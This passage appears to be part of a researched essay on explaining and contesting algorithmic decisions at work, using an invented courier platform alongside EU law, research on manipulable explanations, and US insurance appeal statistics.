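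The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it raises the same problem of which result to explain. For the courier, the result could be the score of 65, the demotion or the lack of offers. Even if the supplier explained the score and the platform explained the demotion, she might still not know why she has no work. The judgment concerned a single agency's assessment, so it does not settle whether anyone must combine the two explanations.

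The Vienna court had worried that a right to information would be useless if companies could supply false information unchecked. The ruling on trade secrets partly addresses this, because the authority or court that weighs the interests sees the disputed material itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that national law may not automatically exclude access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law had such a rule. An authority can compare the real calculation with the explanation, but only if the customer complains and the authority has the expertise.

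### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that the Court interpreted applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone affected by such a decision can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

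Article 86 could fill the gap that the Amsterdam appeal court's reading left for the 100 couriers whose cases a person really reviews. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from a Dutch research programme, gives the similar example of a public body whose software selects people for officials to investigate for fraud. Article 86 might also help when a system that manages workers uses anonymous location data, since the GDPR applies only to personal data.

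Its limits are considerable:

- It covers only the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as worker management, and excludes critical infrastructure.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law can make exceptions.
- It applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right.

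The last limit may matter to couriers, because the Platform Work Directive already gives platform workers a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc also warns that deployers may claim an exemption for systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task. A supplier could describe its fraud score this way, but the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as a fraud score does.

It is unclear in practice when Article 86 starts to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems for managing workers as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. Article 86 is not postponed, but a deployer could argue that the article has nothing to apply to until the classification takes effect.

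The wording also allows uninformative explanations, such as "A fraud score supported the reviewer's decision", which describes the system's role but doesn't help the courier. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes a stricter reading. The deployer would have to disclose the system's purpose, the specific personal data and other inputs, and how it used them to reach the outcome. The test would be whether the explanation lets a person recognise a violation of their rights.

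### Whether deployers can choose a favourable explanation

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations produced after a decision can't serve the law's purposes when the two sides have opposing interests. A company that makes software for diagnosing skin cancer has a reason to explain it well to doctors. But a bank that has refused a loan has a reason to give an explanation that the applicant can't challenge. They reason that an explanation helps people contest a decision, or do better next time, only if it is true, and that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for an output. Whoever gives the explanation can therefore choose among many plausible ones, and nobody can prove that another would have been more correct.

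Experiments by Bordt and colleagues show how much choice there is in explaining a decision. They applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person's income. Each method estimates how much each of the 12 inputs contributed, and the four sets of estimates differed markedly. One reason is that the methods measure different things. LIME measures how the output changes when the person's data change slightly, while SHAP compares the person with a reference group that the company can select. On German credit data with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

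Explanations also depend on the choice of model. Two models trained on diabetes data made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP explained their shared prediction for one patient differently for each model. In another test, SHAP's explanations for a breast cancer model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for a model trained on random labels.

A platform could exploit this without lying. Suppose a courier would have kept her priority if she had either accepted more jobs or worked in a different district. The platform can mention only the jobs, which sounds like advice. Mentioning the district would suggest that the model penalises people for where they work, and might prompt a discrimination claim.

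Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, went further and built models designed to deceive an auditor. Their auditor checks whether men and women who were refused a loan need, on average, equally large changes to get one. The model passes if

| average distance for women − average distance for men | ≤ τ,

where τ is the largest difference the auditor tolerates. The trick exploits the way common methods search for a counterfactual. Like a walker in fog who always goes downhill, the search can stop in a nearby valley even though a better one exists. Slack and colleagues trained the model so that searches from the men's real data ended far away, as they did for women. A tiny alteration to the men's data led the search to a much closer answer. In one example, it was enough to change a man's age by half a year.

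A dishonest lender could therefore show the auditor equal treatment and then secretly give men easier routes to a loan. In tests on loan and crime data, these routes were 2 to 20 times shorter, and Slack and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. The researchers played the dishonest company themselves, so the experiment shows that such deception is possible but does not measure how common it is.

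Slack and colleagues found three defences that made searches more robust: adding random noise to the starting point, allowing fewer inputs to change, and using a simpler model. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended starting from several random points and offering people several different counterfactuals. With either measure, a company can still choose which counterfactuals to show.

A cryptographic method limits that freedom more directly. In *ExpProof* (2025), a company publicly commits to its model and explanation method while keeping the model secret. It supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each explanation, which lets others verify the calculation without seeing the confidential data behind it. The company can't switch models or pick a more convenient method after a complaint. But it still chooses the method at the start, and the proof can't show that it explained the right layer.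 The invented platform, for example, could supply a valid proof for its explanation that three gaps end a demotion, even if that explanation covers the wrong layer.

Bordt and colleagues prefer to test decisions directly, and to forbid opaque models where society is unwilling to give the deployer any discretion. Their objection is much weaker against a written rule. Anyone with the platform's two formulas can calculate that the courier needs two gaps, and the answer doesn't depend on the choice of method. The deployer can still choose which layer to explain, but a law could remove that choice by requiring explanations to start from the outcome that harmed the person.

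### What workers can do with disclosures

In *Rideshare Transparency*, Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2024) argue that drivers need specific information to make decisions about their work and that platforms should be required to publish reports. Their evidence includes interviews and more than a million comments from workers' online communities, which they analysed with a language model. In food delivery, *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) finds that couriers don't see what is happening across the system and have to deal with the resulting friction themselves. An explanation of one courier's data wouldn't supply that context.

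People can find it difficult to obtain even their own data. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) followed people who had moderated online content for outsourcing companies as they used the GDPR to request their records. The obstacles included a broken link and a form that made them repeat the process if they wanted to make two kinds of request. When a company denied or withheld data, the researchers sent up to three follow-up requests, which a courier trying to understand a bad week is unlikely to do.

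In a study of gig workers, transparency helped up to a point, but several layers of explanation at once could overwhelm workers and reduce their trust, according to Scimex's *AI bosses are creating a new problem for gig workers*. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* describes the study's experiment, which compared styles of explanation, such as case-specific details about a late delivery. The study included a survey of more than 1,100 gig workers, according to Information Age's *AI bosses causing headaches for gig workers*.

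This is awkward for layered decisions, because a complete explanation of one has many parts. But trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. A courier might trust "You need three gaps" more than the full account, even though following that advice would cost her £200 and bring her no work. A platform could be both brief and complete by first telling her which change would restore her offers, then giving her the rest if she asks.

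Workers may also understand more together than alone. In a seven-day trial of *Gig2Gether* (2025), a tool for sharing work data, 16 people from three platforms used it to support one another and plan their finances. They could imagine using it to investigate algorithms together, but the trial was too short and small to show whether this would work. Pedrazzi, in *Bridging Law and Code in Algorithmic Management*, proposes that workers use their GDPR right to export their data and pool it in a cooperative. They could then test a platform's account of its "main parameters", a phrase he considers vague enough to limit transparency in practice. He acknowledges that unions and cooperatives often lack the technical means.

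### Privacy International's proposals of 2026

The campaign group Privacy International wants platforms to publish much of this information before anyone complains. In March 2026, Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* called for a public register, in plain language, of every algorithm that affects how a company manages its workers. Each entry would include:

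- the algorithm's purpose, the type of logic it uses, its training data, and whether its output is advisory or decisive;
- the importance of each input, either as a high, medium or low rating or as an exact weight;
- the source of each input and how the company checks its accuracy;
- the authority and training of the people who oversee the decisions.

The proposals also cover scores that one algorithm passes to another. A company would have to describe how it calculates such a score and from which data, so that people can see what went into it. For the invented platform's dispatch software, an entry reading "fraud score: high importance" would not be enough. The entry would also have to mention signal gaps, even though the supplier's software processes them. If an input has no meaning that people could recognise, the company would have to explain how it built and audits the tool, perhaps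 with examples of similar inputs that led to different outputs.

A courier could learn from a register how the system works in general and part of why the company uses it, but not that she has been demoted or what her score is. An explanation's usefulness to her also depends on how much detail is permitted. A "high" rating for signal gaps would alert her to them, but she could calculate that she needs two gaps and not three only from the exact weights and thresholds. A fraudster could use the same figures to work out how often he can interrupt his signal without losing work. Privacy International suggests that collective agreements could give workers access to information about algorithms, on a confidential basis where necessary. Their representatives could then check the full calculation without publishing the thresholds.

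## What makes a decision contestable

A courier who knows exactly why she lost work still has to get the decision changed. A decision is contestable if the people it affects can challenge it before someone able to change it. This has six parts:

- notice of the decision and of the right to challenge it;
- grounds, meaning the kinds of mistake a person may complain about, such as a false record or an unfair rule;
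- access to the evidence behind the decision, and a chance to add to it;
- a decision-maker with the power to change the result;
- a time limit for the answer;
- a remedy that reverses the decision and, where necessary, makes up for its effects.

A failure in any one part can defeat the whole challenge. If each part worked for 80% of couriers, independently of the others, all six would work for only 26% of them (0.8⁶). The demoted courier on the invented platform cannot even begin a challenge, because she receives no notice.

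Limits on the grounds for contesting a decision matter especially in a chain of systems. For example, the platform might let her correct the number of signal gaps it recorded but not challenge its rule that sets the cut-off at 60.

### How contestation differs from explanation, review, recourse and consent

An explanation gives the courier the reason she lost priority, but not necessarily a way to regain it. A review is a second examination of a decision, and it can happen without her taking part. For example, a manager might recheck 50 demotions each month without hearing from any of the couriers.

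Computer scientists use "recourse" for a person's ability to get a different result by changing her situation, for example by buying a newer phone. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) explain in *Conceptualising Contestability* that this narrow idea of recourse assumes the original decision was correct. A courier who contests her demotion claims that it was wrong and that she should have kept her priority with the old phone.

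A courier consents by accepting the platform's terms, before any decision is made. Consent is a weak safeguard at work because refusing may mean losing the job. Adams-Prassl, in *Regulating AI at Work*, cites European guidance that employees are "almost never" in a position to freely give, refuse or withdraw consent. Even a person who freely agreed to automated decisions would not have agreed to mistaken ones.

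### Submissions to an Australian consultation

In 2019 the Australian government asked for comments on eight proposed principles for AI, including contestability. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that mentioned contestability or related ideas. Most came from companies and academics, so they reflect the views of organisations that might have to handle appeals more than those of the people who would bring them.

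The submissions disagreed about what contestability is for. Some treated it as valuable in itself, because people in a democracy should be able to challenge those who have power over them. Others regarded it as part of accountability or fairness, or as a tool for achieving them. The choice matters in practice because, if contestability only serves transparency, a company could publish an explanation, claim to have met the principle and offer no appeal.

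They also disagreed about its scope. The government had proposed a right to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm", but many respondents wanted to include its design, its training data and its effects on whole groups. On the courier platform, the output is a score of 64, while the supplier's choice to count signal gaps is part of the design. The information commissioner's office in the state of Victoria suggested that people should also be able to contest an algorithm that might affect them in the future.

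Most respondents imagined the same procedures people already use against human decisions, such as an internal complaint followed by an ombudsman, a regulator or a court. Lyons and colleagues doubt that these procedures will always suit software, because institutions developed them to correct human errors.

### Contestability by design

In 2019, the legal scholar Marco Almada proposed that designers prepare for disputes before a system makes any decisions. In Lyons and colleagues' summary of this idea, called "contestability by design", a representative sample of the people concerned would help design the system, which should expose some problems early and reduce the need for appeals. The system would later give each person information about the decision and a way to challenge it. Almada also suggests that a trusted third party's software could carry out some reviews. It could check whether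 the platform applied its rules correctly without revealing them, but it couldn't assess whether the rules were fair.

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, built a framework from the existing literature. A summary of *Contestable AI by Design* describes five features, which could take these forms on the invented platform:

| Feature | Possible form |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | The software can't demote anyone because of signal gaps alone |
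| Interactive controls | A courier can mark a street where her phone always loses its signal |
| Explanations | The app lists the gaps that raised her score |
| Requests for human intervention | She can send the case to an employee who can restore her priority |
| Tools for scrutiny | A union can submit test cases and compare the scores |

The control in the second row could prevent a dispute, because the courier would add her evidence before the supplier calculates the score. But a fraudster could mark streets too, so somebody would have to check the entries. There is also little evidence on how well such features work. *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, a later paper by Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, notes that researchers have so far evaluated little of this design knowledge with practitioners.

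### Article 22(3) of the GDPR

EU law already contains a right to contest some decisions. Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies when a company makes a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or because the person has explicitly consented. The company must then provide suitable safeguards, including at least three rights:

- to obtain human intervention from the company;
- to express one's point of view;
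- to contest the decision.

The rights are separate because a company could grant one and withhold the others. An employee might look at the courier's file without hearing from her, or read her message without reconsidering the result. If EU or national law authorises the automated decision instead, that law must contain its own safeguards.

Article 22(3) provides some of the six parts of contestability, and others come from elsewhere. Official guidance suggests that the company must review the decision internally, but Lyons and colleagues point out that nobody has specified how. The GDPR's general rules give a company one month to respond to a request, or up to three in complex cases. They also let people correct inaccurate data and, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, demand an explanation of how the company used their data. Article 22(3) doesn't state what the company owes someone whose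 challenge succeeds.

Its scope is also narrow. The 100 couriers whose cases a person really reviews get none of these three rights from the GDPR, although the Platform Work Directive gives them a review and a remedy. Employees outside platform work lack the directive's protection. Adams-Prassl proposes rights covering any employment decision that software takes or supports. A worker could get written reasons, discuss the facts with a competent person who has authority, obtain a human review, and have the decision corrected if the facts or reasons were wrong. Atkinson and Collins (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, propose that anyone whose working conditions an algorithm influences, including the self-employed, would have a right to contest any decision.

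### Whether a challenge requires an explanation

A person can sometimes contest a decision successfully without knowing anything about the model behind it. Suppose the invented platform closes a courier's account, accusing her of faking three deliveries on 3 March. She was in hospital that day, and somebody had stolen her login. She can win her appeal with her discharge letter, which shows that the accusation is false. Many respondents to the Australian consultation, however, considered an explanation a necessary step towards contesting a decision, and Lyons and colleagues agree.

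She does need to know what the platform accuses her of. If it told her only that she had "violated the terms", she would have no reason to send a hospital letter about 3 March. To challenge the decision, she therefore needs a statement of the case against her, which can be much shorter than an explanation of the model. If this statement counts as an explanation, the respondents are right, but the requirement is modest.

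Other challenges require more information. The courier with the old phone can't argue that tall buildings caused her signal gaps unless she knows that the platform counts them. Someone who suspects that the model disadvantages an ethnic group needs the model's results for many people.

How much a person must know to contest a decision also depends on who has to prove what. Australia's "robodebt" scheme compared welfare records with tax returns and automatically claimed money back from people who seemed to have received too much. Under the law, the government had to prove each debt, but it sent letters pressing recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Recipients therefore had a much greater need to understand the calculation. If a platform had to prove fraud, an accused courier could deny it and wait for the platform's evidence.

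### Explanations that nobody can act on

*Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) calls contestability the "emerging counterpart" of explainability, but a person can have either without the other. Suppose the platform gives the demoted courier a complete explanation, including her five signal gaps, both formulas, the cut-off and the reason for it. A support agent agrees that her phone caused the gaps, but neither he nor his supervisor can change a score. She remains near the bottom of the list, and the explanation makes no difference to her work.

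An explanation may also be the wrong kind for a dispute. A counterfactual describes what would have led to another result, while a court needs to know whether the actual result was justified. Lyons and colleagues therefore think a counterfactual alone is unlikely to support a legal challenge. They also warn that a company could word an explanation so that fewer people object.

Someone with the power to correct the decision may leave most of the harm in place if he corrects only one layer. In the earlier example, the fraud score cut the courier's weekly jobs from 45 to 21, and a second penalty for her acceptance rate cut them to 12. If each stage lasts four weeks and each job pays £5, she loses 96 jobs in the first stage and 132 in the second, worth £1,140 in total. A full remedy would lift both penalties, remove the effect of the poor offers from her acceptance rate and compensate her for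 the lost jobs.

### Who appeals

Few platforms publish enough data to show who challenges their decisions, but US health insurers have to report this data. Insurers use both staff and software to make decisions, so the figures do not isolate automated ones. They do show how often people use their right to appeal when a decision may affect their health or cost them a lot of money.

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the government's insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. For many treatments, patients need the insurer's approval in advance. The health policy organisation KFF analysed the insurers' reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance that people buy for themselves on HealthCare.gov.

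| 2024 | Medicare Advantage | HealthCare.gov plans |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer refused | Approval before treatment | Payment after treatment |
| Full or partial denials | 4.1 million | About 85 million, within the plans' networks |
| Share of denials appealed | 11.5% | About 0.3% |
| Share of appeals in which the insurer kept its decision | 19.3% | 66% |

Patients who still need treatment may have more reason to appeal than those disputing a bill. Even so, almost nine in ten refusals of treatment went unchallenged. Appeal rates also differed between insurers. In Medicare Advantage, patients appealed 1.6% of one large insurer's denials and 19.9% of another's.

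Many people don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they could take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert. HealthCare.gov customers took at least 5,881 cases to outside review in 2024, about 4% of the appeals they had lost.

Workers may also doubt that an appeal would help. In a survey by Britain's Trades Union Congress, which Atkinson and Collins cite, only 21% of workers felt sure that they or their union could successfully dispute decisions made by management software.

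### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Medicare Advantage insurers reversed at least part of their decision in 80.7% of appeals. It would be a mistake to conclude that 80.7% of all their denials were wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those that the insurer reverses, and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If every reversal corrects an error and every other appeal fails for good reason, the error rate among all denials is

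E = a·r + (1 − a)·u.

For 2024, a·r is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9%. The appeals don't measure u, so the reversal rate is compatible with any error rate from 9%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to 98%, if all of them were.

A random sample can narrow this range. The inspector general of the US health department sampled 250 requests for advance approval that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts examined every file, and doctors examined some of the medical records. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

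In the same year, patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to KFF. Setting E to 13% in the formula suggests that about 8% of the unappealed denials were wrong. This estimate is rough because the sample covered only one week and some of the insurers. KFF also notes that some appeals may succeed because the original request lacked a document, in which case the first decision was not necessarily a mistake. If none of the reversals had corrected an error, the share of wrong decisions among unappealed denials would rise to 14%, still far below the reversal rate on appeal.

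However, appeals also missed many errors. Insurers refused 1.5 million requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 refusals after an appeal. If the 2019 error rate of 13% also applied in 2018, about 195,000 refusals were wrong, more than twice the number reversed.

The reversal rate on appeal can be higher or lower than the true error rate. On the invented platform, 30 of the 100 couriers with the highest scores are innocent. Suppose the platform deactivates all 100 and the appeals reviewer never makes a mistake. If 10 innocent couriers and two fraudsters appeal, the reversal rate is 83%. If 10 innocent couriers and 40 fraudsters appeal, it is 20%. The error rate is 30% in both cases, and 20 innocent couriers never appeal. A low reversal rate therefore doesn't prove that the decisions are accurate. To measure its error rate, a platform has to check a random sample of its decisions.

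### Collective challenges

The inspector general's sample also included denials whose causes a single appeal would probably not have removed. Some insurers applied criteria that Medicare's rules did not contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. A patient who appealed might get her own scan, but the insurer could apply the same criterion to the next patient. The inspector general recommended that the agency in charge of Medicare issue new guidance, update its audits and make insurers address their errors. The agency had carried out all three recommendations by July 2025, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General.

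Robodebt shows that a bad rule can stay in use long after people win appeals against it. As Lyons and colleagues recount, a tribunal overturned some debts because of faults in the system as a whole, but the government kept using the system. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund the money only after a class action. Many recipients had never contested their debts. Lyons and colleagues also cite research by the AI Now Institute, which found that governments had used their appeals processes as a reason to resist reform.

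Joint action helps when many people each lose a little. Suppose each of the 400 honest demoted couriers has lost £600, and a lawsuit would cost £30,000. None of them would sue alone, but together they have lost £240,000. They can also combine their evidence, as the drivers in the Oxford audit did, and show that many of them work among tall buildings. Adams-Prassl proposes that workers' representatives should be able to sue on behalf of groups and, with each worker's consent, obtain individual data in machine-readable form.

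An individual appeal is better for facts about one person, such as a courier's being in hospital on 3 March, which a class action would not have established.

### Bargaining over the design

Workers can also try to change a rule before it harms anyone. An opinion article in Social Europe argues that consultation shortly before an employer installs a system gives workers no real influence. If software sets the targets and schedules that unions normally negotiate, these choices can come to look technically necessary. The article therefore calls for collective bargaining over introducing, designing and later modifying such systems. The European Commission hopes to adopt its proposal for a Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December 2026.

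German law already requires management to agree on certain policies with the works council, an elected body that represents a company's employees. These policies include the use of technology to monitor performance.

*Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* describes a laboratory experiment in which the OECD tested what consultation can achieve in three German manufacturing firms. Workers took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system, which the researchers altered in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then consulted one another about the design and agreed on one that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

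This evidence is encouraging but limited. The productivity finding is the participants' judgement of a simulated system, so it doesn't establish what would happen in a working factory. The Social Europe article overstates the finding in its key points, which say that consultation "preserved" the gains. German works councils also have legal powers that may make managers more willing to compromise, and couriers often have no such body. The paper's author, Milanez, calls for research with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

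Bargaining is harder when the employer has bought the software. Atkinson and Collins point out that unions have no relationship with the supplier and no easy way to influence its designs. They propose trained "Technology Representatives" in workplaces and joint liability for companies that develop the tools.

A union's members may also have conflicting interests. On the invented platform, the jobs that the 500 demoted couriers lose go to the other 9,500. A majority could vote to keep the rule, so the demoted couriers would still need a right to appeal as individuals.

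### Cost, delay and gaming

Adobe told the Australian consultation that internal reviews could be a burden on small businesses. On the invented platform, a 20-minute review by an employee who earns £30 an hour costs £10. If all 500 demoted couriers appealed, the reviews would cost £5,000, as much as the demotion rule saves the company in a week. If only 11.5% appealed, as in Medicare Advantage, they would cost about £575. But an appeals system that is affordable only because most people don't appeal does little for those people. The platform could cut the cost more fairly by making fewer wrong demotions. If it refused appeals, the couriers would bear the cost of its errors in lost income.

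Researchers at the University of New South Wales worried that a large number of objections could block decisions and leave people waiting for redress. The harm from a delay depends on whether the decision stays in force during the review. Suppose all 500 couriers appeal and the reviews take two weeks. If the platform suspends the demotions until then, the 100 dishonest couriers cost it £50 a week each, or £10,000 in total. If it leaves the demotions in place, and each honest courier loses 24 jobs a week at £5 each, the 400 honest couriers lose £96,000. Other couriers earn most of that money instead, so suspending the demotions mainly protects people from losing income over an accusation that nobody has checked. For a few couriers suspected of large thefts, it could be better to demote them immediately.

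Dishonest users can also exploit appeals. A fraudster has little to lose by appealing, and the evidence he receives may help him avoid detection next time. The platform can reduce this risk by disclosing the dates and times of the signal gaps but not the formula. An honest courier needs the dates and times to find her evidence. A fraudster already knows when he interrupted his signal, so he would learn only which interruptions the platform had noticed. The reviewer can also give more weight to records that the courier doesn't control, such as the time a restaurant handed over the food. Some fraudsters would still win, and the platform would have to weigh that against leaving honest couriers with no way to clear their names.
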